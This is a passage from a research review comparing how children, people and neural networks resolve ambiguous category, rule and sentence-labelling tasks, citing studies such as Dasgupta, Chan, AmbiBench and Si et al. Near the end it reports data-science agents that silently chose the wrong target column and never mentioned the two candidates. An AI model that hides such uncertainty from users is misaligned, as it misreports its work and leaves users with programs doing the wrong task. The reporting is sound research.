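| Deciding feature | Pairs | Children with 1, 3 and 6 labels | Network with 1, 3 and 6 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | Well aligned | 1.00, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.53, 0.69, 0.80 |
| Pattern | Well aligned | 1.00, 0.94, 1.00 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.90 |
| Size | Well aligned | 0.69, 0.88, 1.00 | 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 |
| Shape | Poorly aligned | 0.79, 0.94, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.53, 0.60 |
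| Pattern | Poorly aligned | 0.81, 0.73, 0.82 | 0.72, 0.98, 0.93 |
| Size | Poorly aligned | 0.56, 0.62, 0.48 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |

With one label and well-aligned pairs, the children learned shape perfectly and found size hardest. The network did best on size and was close to guessing on shape. Poor alignment hurt the children's learning of size and pattern but had no reliable effect on their learning of shape. Extra labels helped the network learn shape only when the pairs were well aligned.

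Size may be easy for the network because a larger object covers more of the picture. Children have good reason to ignore size, since a small cup and a large cup are both cups.

However, the network got more information about the unlabelled pairs than the children did. The children heard only "Look at these!" and had to work out whether the two objects belonged together. The network received a signal indicating whether they did, and its training made the internal codes of matching objects more alike and those of mismatched objects less alike. Even when only one pair was labelled, the network therefore had information about the category from all six.

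Because "one label" gave the network much more information, the results can't show which learner needs fewer labels. The extra information also makes the network's 0.91 on size hard to interpret. When two objects differ only in size, a signal that they don't match almost reveals the answer. The network received the same kind of signal about shape and still scored only 0.53, so the extra help can't explain that low score. But it could explain part of the gap between the network's size and shape scores if the signal was easier to use for size.

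The scoring also differed. Qiu and Leong scored the children only on the six new objects that belonged to the category, but scored the network on every image. A child who called all 12 objects modis would score 1.00, while a network that put every image in the category would score about 0.50 on a balanced test. This may have raised the children's scores, but a habit of saying yes would raise them for both size and shape. So the finding that children learn shape more easily than size is more reliable than any direct comparison of the children's scores with the network's.

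The children and the network still had unequal experience. The children had been learning names for at least five years, while Qiu and Leong leave the effect of pretraining the network to future work. The network went through its training pictures 200 times. The 24 children were spread over 18 conditions, and each of their averages is based on only about eight children.

The task also wasn't always underspecified. A single well-aligned pair in which only one object is a modi is enough to identify the rule if the learner notices the one difference, but a pair in which both are modis can leave several rules possible. The scores therefore reflect both the learners' preferences and how well they used the evidence. Qiu and Leong recommend comparing how each learner's results change across conditions, which is more informative here than averaging over all conditions.

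### Whether a shared preference brings the same answers

ResNet-50 prefers texture and people prefer shape, so one would expect them to classify cue-conflict images differently. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found little agreement between them beyond chance. A network with a human-level shape score would at least have higher raw agreement with people. If a person and a network each chose shape over texture on 96% of the same images, they could disagree on at most 8% of them.

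But the shape score ignores answers that match neither feature, and there can be many of these. The most shape-biased network that Hermann and colleagues trained named the shape on 38.3% of the images, the texture on 23.3%, and something else on the remaining 38.4%. People also found a substantial fraction of such images hard to recognise. A network could match people's shape score and still give different answers from people on all the images where the answers matched neither shape nor texture.

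Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, studied which categories such wrong answers fall into. They compared about 83,000 human responses with the answers of image networks, using photographs in 16 categories with 12 kinds of distortion, such as noise, rotation and low contrast. In Tamkin and colleagues' terms, the inputs are unclear rather than the task. The results show what a learner falls back on when an image is hard to recognize, but not which of two rules it would choose.

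A confusion is directional if it happens more often one way than the other. If a network labels 20% of bears "dog" but only 6% of dogs "bear", the difference for that pair is 0.14. Caglar and colleagues measured the share of category pairs with any such difference (breadth) and the average size of the difference in those pairs (strength).

| | Breadth | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
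| All networks | 0.535 | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on one kind of distortion | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on mixtures of noise | 0.583 | 0.025 |

In many pairs of categories, people mistook one category for the other slightly more often than the reverse. The networks showed this imbalance in fewer pairs, but it was more than three times as large. Overall accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the three standard networks were not significantly different from people on that measure. Training on one kind of distortion or on mixtures of noise made the imbalances even smaller than people's. It also spread them over somewhat more pairs than in the three standard networks, whose breadth was about 0.45, but still over fewer pairs than in people.

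Some of the breadth in the human data may come from slips. People had very little time to respond, and breadth counts any difference, however small, so a few stray clicks would raise it. But human slips can't explain the networks' strong one-way confusions.

Caglar and colleagues also asked whether the pattern of a system's mistakes predicts how well it handles pictures of declining quality. In simulations with accuracy held equal, many weak biases and a few strong ones had opposite effects on how much information about the correct category remained. In the data from people and real networks, differences in accuracy accounted for most of the relationship, so the support for this part of their argument comes mainly from the simulations.

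Newer designs also show this gap. Caglar and colleagues examined 15 more recent systems and picked the six that ranked as most human-like on an existing benchmark, which compares the images that networks and people get wrong. One of the six was CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions. The six had an average breadth of 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people. (The human figure is higher than before because this analysis pooled more responses, which leaves fewer pairs with no difference.) So even networks that tend to fail on the same pictures as people often give different wrong answers.

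Demircan, Saanum and colleagues report a more favourable result for models like CLIP in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*. They compared how people and networks learn tasks from images, using the networks' internal representations of the pictures. Both could learn the tasks, and multimodal models, which combine pictures with text, performed in a particularly human-like way. Captions record what people choose to mention about a picture, so learning from them may bring a network's categories closer to people's, although Demircan and colleagues found that several factors mattered. Their result doesn't contradict the finding about confusions, because a network can represent clear pictures in a way that supports human-like learning and still mistake a blurred bear for something that no person would.

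## Generalizing by a rule or by resemblance to examples

Two learners can both prefer shape to colour and still classify new objects differently. One may use the fewest features that explain the examples, so that it calls anything round a fep whatever its colour. The other may compare a new object with all the examples it remembers, on every feature, but give shape more weight. Psychologists call the first approach rule-based generalization and the second exemplar-based generalization.

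People generalize both by rules and by resemblance to examples. In Robert Nosofsky's 1986 model, a person compares a new object with the remembered members of each category and tends to choose the category with the greater total similarity. Similarity can influence people even when they know a rule. Allen and Brooks (1991) taught participants an explicit rule for sorting invented animals, but the participants still made more mistakes on new animals that looked like a remembered animal from the other category. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that people often depart from rules in language too, so a network that always followed rules would not be especially human-like.

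Generalizing by a rule and generalizing by resemblance to examples are probably best seen as two ends of a scale. If someone pays attention to only one feature when judging similarity, Nosofsky's model gives nearly the same answers as a rule based on that feature.

### Three sets of examples and one green circle

Dasgupta and colleagues designed a test that separates which feature a learner prefers from how many features it uses. Every learner must name a green circle after seeing examples that differ across three conditions. The intended rule is colour in all three.

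| Condition | Examples | Rule learner's answer | Exemplar learner's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cue conflict | Green diamond "dax", purple circle "fep" | Depends on its preferred feature | Even split |
| Zero shot | Green diamond "dax", purple diamond "fep" | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond "dax", purple diamond "fep", purple circle "fep" | dax | Even split |

The exemplar learner in this table gives both features equal weight, so its answers follow from counting shared features. In cue conflict, the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with the fep, so the two tie. In zero shot, where the learner has never seen a circle, the green circle shares its colour with the dax and nothing with the fep. Partial exposure includes the purple circle again, so the tie returns. The purple diamond doesn't break the tie because it shares neither feature with the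 green circle.

Adding the purple diamond means that diamonds have both names, so colour can explain the examples but shape alone can't. A rule learner that prefers shape would therefore call the green circle a fep in cue conflict and a dax in partial exposure.

Partial exposure is still underspecified, because the rule "a dax is both green and diamond-shaped" also fits all three examples and makes the green circle a fep. The rule learner rejects this rule only because it uses more features than necessary, and the condition measures this preference for rules with fewer features.

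Dasgupta and colleagues turn the answers into two scores. Accuracy here means the share of green circles that the learner calls "dax":

feature bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy in partial exposure

A positive feature bias means the learner prefers colour, and a negative one means it prefers shape. An exemplar bias of 0 means the learner follows a rule. The zero-shot condition is the baseline because a learner that fails there either hasn't learned the colour rule or can't apply it to a new shape. The figures below are invented.

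| Invented learner | Cue conflict | Zero shot | Partial exposure | Feature bias | Exemplar bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule learner that prefers shape | 0% | 100% | 100% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Exemplar learner with no preferred feature | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exemplar learner that gives shape more weight | 30% | 95% | 35% | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The last learner has the highest exemplar bias, but part of that score comes from its preference for shape, which lowers its accuracy in the partial-exposure condition to below 50%. The preference can't affect the zero-shot condition, where every example has the same shape. So exemplar bias is hard to interpret without also knowing the feature bias.

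Dasgupta and colleagues did not test people, but they expect them to behave like the rule learner that prefers shape. Their expectation about partial exposure matters most for the comparison, because that is the condition where they expect people and networks to differ.

### Dots, film reviews and faces

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the measures on clouds of dots in a plane, where the two coordinates stood in for colour and shape. Neither coordinate was easier to learn, so feature bias was zero by design.

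A linear model, which can only separate the dots with a straight line, had an exemplar bias of zero. A Gaussian process, which labels a new dot by its similarity to the training dots, had a high exemplar bias. Neural networks fell in between. Widening a network from 2 units to 16 raised its exemplar bias, but the bias of a deeper, more flexible network was no higher.

Dasgupta and colleagues also used the simpler models to check the measure. When they gave the linear model an extra input that combined both features, it showed an exemplar bias, which disappeared when they penalised the model for using more inputs than it needed. The Gaussian process became more exemplar-based when they made it rely on closer dots.

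They then trained a small text network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The word "film" replaced shape as a cue, since it occurs in about half of the reviews of each kind. In the cue conflict condition, where sentiment and the word predicted the label equally well, the network followed sentiment on only 19.7% of the test reviews. It scored 84% in the zero-shot condition and 30.1% in the partial exposure condition, an exemplar bias of 0.54.

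The exemplar bias of 0.54 probably overstates how exemplar-based the network was. An exemplar learner that weighted sentiment and the word equally would score about 50% in partial exposure. If it scored 84% in zero shot, its exemplar bias would be about 0.34. The remaining 0.20 or so reflects the network's strong preference for the word.

Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment on photographs of faces deals with this problem better, because it used six pairs of features and image networks of many sizes. The networks learned one feature more easily than the other in some pairs ("male" more easily than "high cheekbones") and learned both about equally easily in others, such as "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick". Exemplar bias was larger where the networks preferred the unintended feature. But the trend across pairs implied some exemplar bias even with no feature bias, and network size made no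 difference.

Extra examples can therefore make a network worse. Blond men are rare in this collection of photographs. When the task was to recognise men, a network trained without any blond people classified blond men correctly 75% of the time. Adding blond women to the training pictures reduced this to 60%. The extra pictures were consistent with the rule the network had already learned, so a rule learner would not have needed to change its answers. When the task was to recognise blond hair, adding men who weren't blond reduced accuracy on blond men from 68% to 50%.

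In partial exposure every circle is purple, so colour and shape have a correlation of 0.58. Dasgupta and colleagues tried other mixtures with the same correlation and found accuracy close to the zero-shot level, so the correlation alone doesn't predict the result. The check is limited, however, because if half the examples are green, any other mixture with that correlation must include some green circles, and the network then trains on the combination used in the test.

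### Learning from weights and learning from a prompt

These networks all learned by changing their weights. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) applied partial exposure to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They compared how transformers generalize from information stored in their weights with how they generalize from information given in context.

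They started by testing small transformers on invented objects, each a string of numbers whose two halves served as its features. To test learning from weights, they trained a transformer on the partial-exposure examples. It then named the missing combination entirely by rule. To test learning from context, they first trained a transformer to look up names among 12 labelled examples in its input. A rule and a comparison of whole objects worked equally well for this task. When the input contained partial-exposure examples, the transformer split its answers evenly between the two names, as an exemplar learner would. It wasn't guessing at random, because it didn't choose a third name that was also available.

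A language model with 70 billion parameters (weights) gave a different result. Chan and colleagues described coloured shapes to it in words, with nonsense words as the names. The model preferred colour in a control condition like cue conflict, and they used its answers there as the baseline for an exemplar learner. Partial exposure moved the answers from this baseline towards the feature that explained the names, whether that was colour or shape, so the model was partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion parameters was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion behaved like an exemplar learner.

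Chan and colleagues suggest that large language models learn to use rules in context because language combines a limited set of words in regular patterns. They could not test this on the language models, but they showed that a small transformer learned to use rules in context after training on sequences that required a rule. Making the small transformers larger without this training did not have the same effect.

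The preference for colour is surprising because people extend names by shape, and the image network Inception also favoured shape over colour. Chan and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they mention pragmatics, the way people choose words to suit a purpose. A writer who mentions that a circle is green may do so because the colour matters. A model can be fairly rule-based and still differ from people when cues conflict.

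Dasgupta's group called neural networks exemplar-based, while Chan's called a transformer rule-based when it generalized from its weights and a language model partly rule-based when it generalized from context. Part of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Suppose a model calls the green circle "dax" 50% of the time in cue conflict, 75% in partial exposure and 100% in zero shot (invented figures again). Dasgupta's group would compare 75% with 100%, get an exemplar bias of 0.25, and call the model "exemplar-based". Chan's group would compare 75% with 50%, get a movement of 0.25 towards the rule, and call the same model "partially rule-based".

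Differences in the materials also explain some of the conflict. The film reviews and many of the face pictures had one feature that was easier to learn, whereas Chan and colleagues designed their invented objects so that both features were equally easy. But that can't explain why ordinary networks were only partly rule-based on the dots, where the features were also equally easy to learn. The networks also had different designs, and the objects had many more dimensions than the dots, but neither paper isolates the effect of either difference.

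The language models in this comparison are from 2022. More recently, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models generalized better on average from examples in context than from fine-tuning, and that adding inferences made in context to the fine-tuning data improved generalization. But it measured how well models extend new information rather than which of two rules they follow, and it tested too few models to show how general the pattern is.

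### People and transformers with the same training

Neither Dasgupta's group nor Chan and colleagues tested people. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) trained 530 people and small transformers on the same task. Each trial showed a picture in the middle of a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers. The correct number was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. A learner could discover this rule or memorise which number went with each picture.

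Applying the rule and recalling memorised answers both worked during training, so the test included items on which the two strategies gave different answers. People and transformers mostly followed the rule when all pictures had been equally common in training, and mostly answered from memory when a few pictures had kept recurring.

Tests on new pictures showed the same change. People who had seen varied pictures applied the rule to new ones with 86% accuracy, compared with 17% for those who had seen the most repetitive set. Transformers scored close to 100% after training on varied pictures and about 10%, which is chance, after training on the most repetitive set.

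This is the best evidence here that people and networks can resolve an ambiguity in the same way, because both received the same kind of training and faced the same conflict. But it covers only part of the distinction between rules and exemplars, since recalling the number for a familiar picture doesn't require judging how similar a new object is to an old one. The result also suggests that neither people nor transformers have a fixed preference for rules, because changing the variety of the examples was enough to reverse their preference.

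### The order of the examples

The same examples can lead to different habits when presented in a different order. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) tried to reproduce two findings from earlier experiments with people. People learn better from examples in blocks, with all of one category before the other, when one feature decides the category, but they learn better from a random mixture when the category depends on two features together.

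A transformer that learned only by changing its weights did better with mixed examples in both cases, because learning the second block overwrote what it had learned from the first. Russin and colleagues then trained a transformer to learn from context on many blocked tasks with simple rules. On new tasks of this kind, it learned better in context when the examples were blocked. When both features mattered, learning in context mostly failed, the errors led to weight changes, and mixing again worked better. One network thus showed both human patterns, but the advantage of blocks depended on the practice tasks being blocked. The experiment shows how a network could develop these patterns, but doesn't establish that people develop them the same way.

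Two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, showed the advantage of blocks without any such practice. The task came from an experiment in which people learned where coloured animals belonged on a grid. Colour set one coordinate and the kind of animal set the other, and participants saw 9 of the 25 combinations. After blocked training, 47 of 58 people generalized to the other combinations, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed training. The models, given the nine examples in a prompt, also generalized well and did better with blocks. *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks* (2024), an earlier version of the work, speculates that the models learned this from human writing, which tends to put related things next to each other.

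The transformer that learned only from its weights failed on new combinations in the grid, whereas Chan and colleagues found that learning from weights follows rules. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Chan's task only required the network to ignore a feature, while the grid required it to combine two. The transformer that succeeded on the grid in context had been trained on tasks with rules, and such training also made Chan's small transformer use rules in context.

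Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, compared people and networks more closely by training one small network on the exact sequence of trials that each of 207 people saw. The task was to sort eight drawings of bugs into good and bad. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Some participants started with no exceptions and saw more as training went on, some saw a constant mixture, and some started with many exceptions and ended with none. The table shows the strategies that best described people and networks in a final test.

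| Order of training | People: rule and exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exceptions increase | 65% | 22% | 51% | 19% |
| Constant mixture | 44% | 30% | 41% | 40% |
| Exceptions decrease | 19% | 57% | 29% | 58% |

With the constant mixture, both kinds of learner at first got the exceptions wrong more often than chance, because they applied the one-feature rule to them. This is some evidence that both prefer simple rules. The experiment doesn't test partial exposure, because the final test used the same eight bugs as the training and each had a correct answer.

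The similarity is also less striking than it looks in the table. Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and noise to match people's average accuracy. On average, the networks' mix of strategies differed by 9.1 percentage points from that of people with the same training order, and by only 12.0 points when the researchers shuffled the networks between orders. So training order accounts for a small part of the match.

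In another experiment, 1,027 people first sorted different bugs, either by one feature or by a combination of two. Gradually increasing the exceptions raised the share who learned both the rule and the exceptions from 42% to 79% among those who had practised with one feature, and from 51% to 73% among those who had practised with two. The gradual increase also helped networks, and it helped them more after practice with one feature.

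Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found that people learned the clockwise rule better when the varied pictures came first, and still memorised the repeated ones afterwards. The transformers also learned the rule from the varied pictures, but lost it during the repetitive half of training. Rubruck's networks, by contrast, benefited from seeing the simple cases first.

This is probably because the transformers' training eventually contained no varied pictures, whereas half of the bugs in Rubruck's final block still followed the rule. Rubruck's networks also did worse on the exceptions when these disappeared towards the end of training, but a further block of mixed examples removed that disadvantage. Whether a network relies on a rule or on memory may therefore depend heavily on its most recent training examples. People seem less vulnerable to this, though those who stopped seeing exceptions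 also forgot many of them.

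## Labelling sentences when two features fit the labels

A sentence has many features that could decide its label, such as its subject, tone, length and last punctuation mark. In two sets of experiments, researchers gave language models a few labelled sentences in which two features fitted the labels equally well. Tamkin and colleagues mostly measured how quickly a learner finds a feature that the experimenter picked at random, while Si and colleagues measured which feature a model prefers.

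### Finding a feature picked at random

Tamkin and colleagues built a benchmark called AmbiBench from sentence templates. Each sentence has two features that could decide its label. The benchmark uses three such pairs, for six features in all.

| Pair of features | Example sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Human or animal subject; indoor or outdoor location | "The researcher is in the museum." |
| Religious or secular leader; "he" or "she" | "He is in the museum with the rabbi." |
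| Proper or common noun; negated or not | "Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio." |

In one experiment, each prompt had two labelled sentences and a third to label. If "The hawk is in the canyon" has the label X and "The director is in the museum" has the label Y, then X could mean "animal" or "outdoors". The third sentence, "The hiker is in the meadow", is X if location decides the label and Y if the subject does. An instruction above the sentences either named the category or had the words "category withheld" in its place.

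Each model answered 720 prompts with each kind of instruction, but each person answered only one prompt, because someone who saw several could have learned from the earlier ones. The human samples were therefore small, with 51 people given instructions that withheld the category and 33 given instructions that named it.

When the instruction named the category, people made no mistakes on five of the six features. Two large models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did nearly as well. All the other models did poorly, including davinci, a plain model with 175 billion parameters, and smaller models trained on human feedback. Neither size nor human feedback was enough alone. When the instruction didn't name the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%. Some plain models scored lower because they answered with letters other than X and Y.

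In another experiment, people and models weren't told the category, but they labelled 20 sentences one after another and were shown the right answer after each guess. Ninety-six people took part, 16 for each feature. The two large models trained on human feedback did better than people. People did about as well as two plain models, J1-Jumbo with 178 billion parameters and curie with only 6.7 billion. Davinci did worse than curie, and so did Flan-T5, a model fine-tuned on written instructions. Tamkin and colleagues added Flan-T5 in the published version.

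Everyone fell well short of an ideal learner, which answers perfectly once the examples identify the feature and guesses until then. The two features vary independently, so each sentence after the first has an even chance of separating them. The probability that both still fit after n examples is

(1/2)^(n − 1)

which is about 6% after five examples. The ideal learner would therefore get about 97% of its next answers right.

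Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best models "superhuman", because the participants were only one sample of people and may have tired or lost concentration. The researchers found no sign of careless guessing, though, and most participants spent four to eight minutes on the task.

### What a preference does to the score

AmbiBench picks the target feature at random, so preferences for one feature mostly cancel out in the average. A learner that always goes by the subject scores 100% when the subject is the target and 0% when the location is, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. People scored about 50% overall when they weren't told the category, but that score can't show whether they had preferences.

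People's 100% on negation suggests that they preferred it to proper nouns, the feature paired with it. Their score on proper nouns is a check on this. Suppose "The student was not in the hotel lobby" is labelled X, "Lebron James is in the theatre" is labelled Y, and the sentence to label is "Christopher Nolan could not be in the house". The answer is X if the target is negation and Y if it is proper nouns. Participants can't tell from the prompt which feature is the target, so someone who always follows negation will get every item wrong when the target is proper nouns.

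If people prefer negation, their proper-noun score should be close to zero. A score near 50% would suggest that their 100% on negation was luck. Tamkin and colleagues comment on the negation score but not on the proper-noun score. If their figure of about 50% is an average over all six features, people must have averaged about 40% on the other five, which would fit a very low score on proper nouns. Luck is also an unlikely explanation because, even with only about eight people per feature, guessing would produce a perfect score on at least one of the six features roughly 2% of the time. So people probably do prefer negation in these sentences, and the models did not share that preference.

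A smaller demonstration in the same paper comes closer to testing a model's preference. Text-davinci-002 had to write commands that create online storage for named people, given two examples that both had Japanese names and put the storage in Japan. For the next name, it sometimes changed the location, and did so far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding an example that used a name of the same origin as the next name, but still put the storage in Japan, almost eliminated the problem. A user who hadn't thought to include such a name would have had little reason to suspect that names affected the location.

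### Training on ambiguous examples

Tamkin and colleagues suspected that human feedback helped because some of the data contained unclear instructions followed by clarifying examples. To test this, they fine-tuned davinci on 272 AmbiBench prompts, 68 for each of four features, tested it on the remaining pair of features, and repeated this for each pair. The fine-tuned models matched text-davinci-002 and seemed to outperform it over the first eight examples.

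A control group of models learned from the same kinds of sentences, but only one feature varied within each prompt. For example, the subjects might be people and animals while every location was indoors. These models didn't improve at all, so the gain came from practice at working out which of two varying features matched the labels, not from practice with the format.

The fine-tuned models learned to use evidence that separates two features, which is a valuable skill but not a human-like inductive bias. AmbiBench provides that evidence within a few sentences. When a user provides none, the model still has to rely on its preference between the features, and the 272 prompts were not designed to make that preference resemble people's.

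Models that labelled sentences correctly also couldn't always state the rule. After 20 examples, the researchers asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to name the withheld category. The models sometimes identified religious leaders and proper nouns, but struggled with the other features. A user who asked these models to describe the task would often have received a wrong answer or none, even when the labels were right.

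### Which feature a model prefers

Si and colleagues gave 16 ambiguous examples to davinci and text-davinci-002, then tested the models on 1,200 disambiguating items. They did this for four kinds of text. Each kind had one feature that the dataset normally uses as its label, plus several alternative features. The table shows how often the models' answers followed the usual feature, averaged over the alternatives.

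| Usual feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a review is positive | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Whether the answer to a question is yes | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 45.8% | 45.9% |

Text-davinci-002 and davinci each labelled over 98% of items by sentiment when the alternative was the review's length or its final punctuation mark. When the alternative was the topic (films or restaurants), text-davinci-002 labelled 92.4% of items by sentiment and davinci only 56.1%.

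On inference and question answering, davinci tended to use the alternative features, such as whether the two sentences came from a government document or from fiction, while text-davinci-002 tended to use the dataset's label. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions and good responses to them, may explain the difference. But the two models also had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

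When sentiment competed with the word "nice" or "food", davinci followed sentiment on 95.5% of items. Dasgupta and colleagues found the reverse with their small text network, which mostly followed the word "film" when it competed with sentiment. The words and the method of learning differed, but pretraining on a large body of text probably accounts for much of the contrast. Without pretraining, a network has no basis for giving sentiment more weight than a single common word.

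The study had no human participants, so it measures the models' agreement with dataset labels rather than with people. The two may often coincide, because people chose the labels as things worth knowing. Hardly anyone would expect a full stop to matter more than whether the reviewer liked the film. But people might well sort praised films and criticised restaurants by topic, so davinci's nearly even split could be closer to human behaviour there than text-davinci-002's strong preference for sentiment. Si and colleagues also note that instruction tuning might have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. Its preference may therefore come from that training rather than from a humanlike sense of what matters in a text.

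### Steering a model towards the other feature

A mismatched preference would matter less if users could easily correct it. Si and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, one at a time, to make the models use the alternative feature:

| Change to the prompt | Accuracy on the alternative feature, davinci | Accuracy on the alternative feature, text-davinci-002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
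| Add an instruction describing the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Replace 0 and 1 with labels that hint at the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Explain the label after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Make half the examples fit only this feature | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Instructions raised text-davinci-002's accuracy by 24.2 percentage points but did not improve davinci's. Explanations raised text-davinci-002's accuracy by 33.8 points. These were fixed sentences, such as one saying that the review ends with an exclamation mark, so the answer is 1.

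The last row is the most surprising. Eight of the 16 examples contradicted the usual feature, yet text-davinci-002 followed the alternative feature on only about half of the items. In the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, where the teacher gives the wrong name 5% of the time, one contradicting example shifts the odds by a factor of 19, so eight would shift them by a factor of about 17 billion, enough to overturn almost any prior.

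This average combines two very different results. The eight examples raised accuracy on the alternative feature from 7.6% to 99.3% when that feature was the topic of a review, but only from 0.9% to 2.0% when it was the final punctuation mark. Even an instruction to predict the punctuation mark raised accuracy on punctuation to only about 15%, and explanations raised it to 49.5%.

A strong prior for sentiment can't easily account for the punctuation result, because a learner that weighed the evidence would have revised it. Si and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may be bad at recognising some features, particularly those unrelated to meaning. In-context learning may also work partly by recognising a task the model already knows, in which case the examples serve more as a reminder of sentiment analysis than as evidence about a new rule. Either way, a "feature bias" in these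 models reflects both their preference for certain features and their ability to detect them, and the accuracy score doesn't separate the two.

The effect of wording was just as uneven. In question answering, one alternative feature was whether the question used a form of "be" or "do". With the labels "be" and "do", text-davinci-002 followed this feature on 99.9% of items, compared with 20.3% originally. With a written instruction to follow it, the model did so on only 16.5%. The model could clearly detect the feature, so the instruction failed here for some other reason.

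### Whether newer models notice the ambiguity

Both studies used models from 2022 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a repeat of either experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Current models may no longer ignore a plain instruction about punctuation. Recent researchers have mostly studied whether a model notices that a request has several meanings and tells the user.

Early results were poor. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), human judges accepted only 32% of GPT-4's explanations of what ambiguous sentences could mean, compared with 90% of the explanations in the dataset. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), Su and Cardie tested separately whether models notice an ambiguity and whether they act on it. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One ambiguous question was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the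 films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

When the researchers asked the models whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When they asked the models to answer the questions, over 95% of responses typically contained an answer, and at most about 5% contained a clarifying question. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

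The gap between how often the models recognize ambiguity and how often they ask about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a tendency to use that label. In the answering test, the prompt told the models to answer directly, which discouraged clarifying questions. The models tested were also older ones, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5, with none from 2026.

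Su and Cardie also found that people and models differed in the kinds of ambiguity they identified. People often identified missing scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could call for a continent or a single battle. Models did so less often and more often identified a name shared by several people or things. A model's clarifying questions may therefore address different ambiguities from a person's.

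A model's internal activity may contain more information about ambiguity than its answers do. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compared ways of telling ambiguous questions from clear ones in small open models. Each signal's score is the probability that it ranks a random ambiguous question above a random clear one, so 0.5 is chance. Internal representations scored about 0.73 in a version of Llama 3.1 and 0.72 in Qwen3. Measures of how uncertain the model was about its answer scored only slightly above 0.5, so a model can be confident about one reading of a question that has several. But internal representations scored only 0.43 to 0.59 on two other sets of questions, so the higher scores may partly reflect peculiarities of the first set.

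The most recent models in these tests were no better at raising doubts unprompted. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as data-science agents. In 51 tasks, the agent had to build a program that predicts one column of a table. For a task about bicycle hire, the researchers renamed the target column from "count" to "val_1", added a similar column called "val_2", and told the agent to "predict value". The agents chose the wrong column in 39–63% of the tasks, depending on the model, and never mentioned that there were two candidates.

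The error rates alone mean little, because the researchers made the two columns as hard to tell apart as they could. An agent that picked at random would be wrong about half the time, and one that always picked "val_1" would be wrong in 20 of the 51 tasks, or 39%. The agents' silence about this problem is more informative, because nothing prevented them from noting it or declining to choose. In practice, a user would receive a working program that might do the wrong task. The column names are artificial, though, and real tables usually contain more clues to what the user wants.

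When Stoisser and colleagues let agents ask one question before starting a task, the answer recovered much of the lost performance, but the agents were bad at judging when to ask. They asked about clear tasks too when the prompt encouraged questions, and guessed on ambiguous ones when it discouraged questions. The researchers could detect both mistakes because they had paired every ambiguous task with its clear original. *AmbiK* also pairs its 1,000 ambiguous kitchen commands with clear versions.

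## Learning grammar and invented instructions

To turn "My walrus does move" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. "Does" is an auxiliary, a helping verb like "can" or "has". Two rules give the right question here: move the first auxiliary in the sentence, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The first rule uses only word order, while the second uses grammatical structure.

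The rules can give different results when a sentence has a relative clause (one that describes a noun). In "The boy who has talked can read", the relative clause is "who has talked", so "has" comes before the main auxiliary, "can".

| Rule | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Move the main auxiliary | Can the boy who has talked read? |
| Move the first auxiliary | Has the boy who talked can read? |

Unlike the dax problem, this task has a correct answer in English. It is underspecified only for a learner who has never heard a question like this.

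The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear such questions but still learn the main-auxiliary rule, so they must have an innate preference for rules based on structure. Others dispute that these questions are rare. Pullum and Scholz (2002) found examples in the *Wall Street Journal*, in literature and arguably in speech to children. Children might also learn from other kinds of sentences that English grammar depends on structure.

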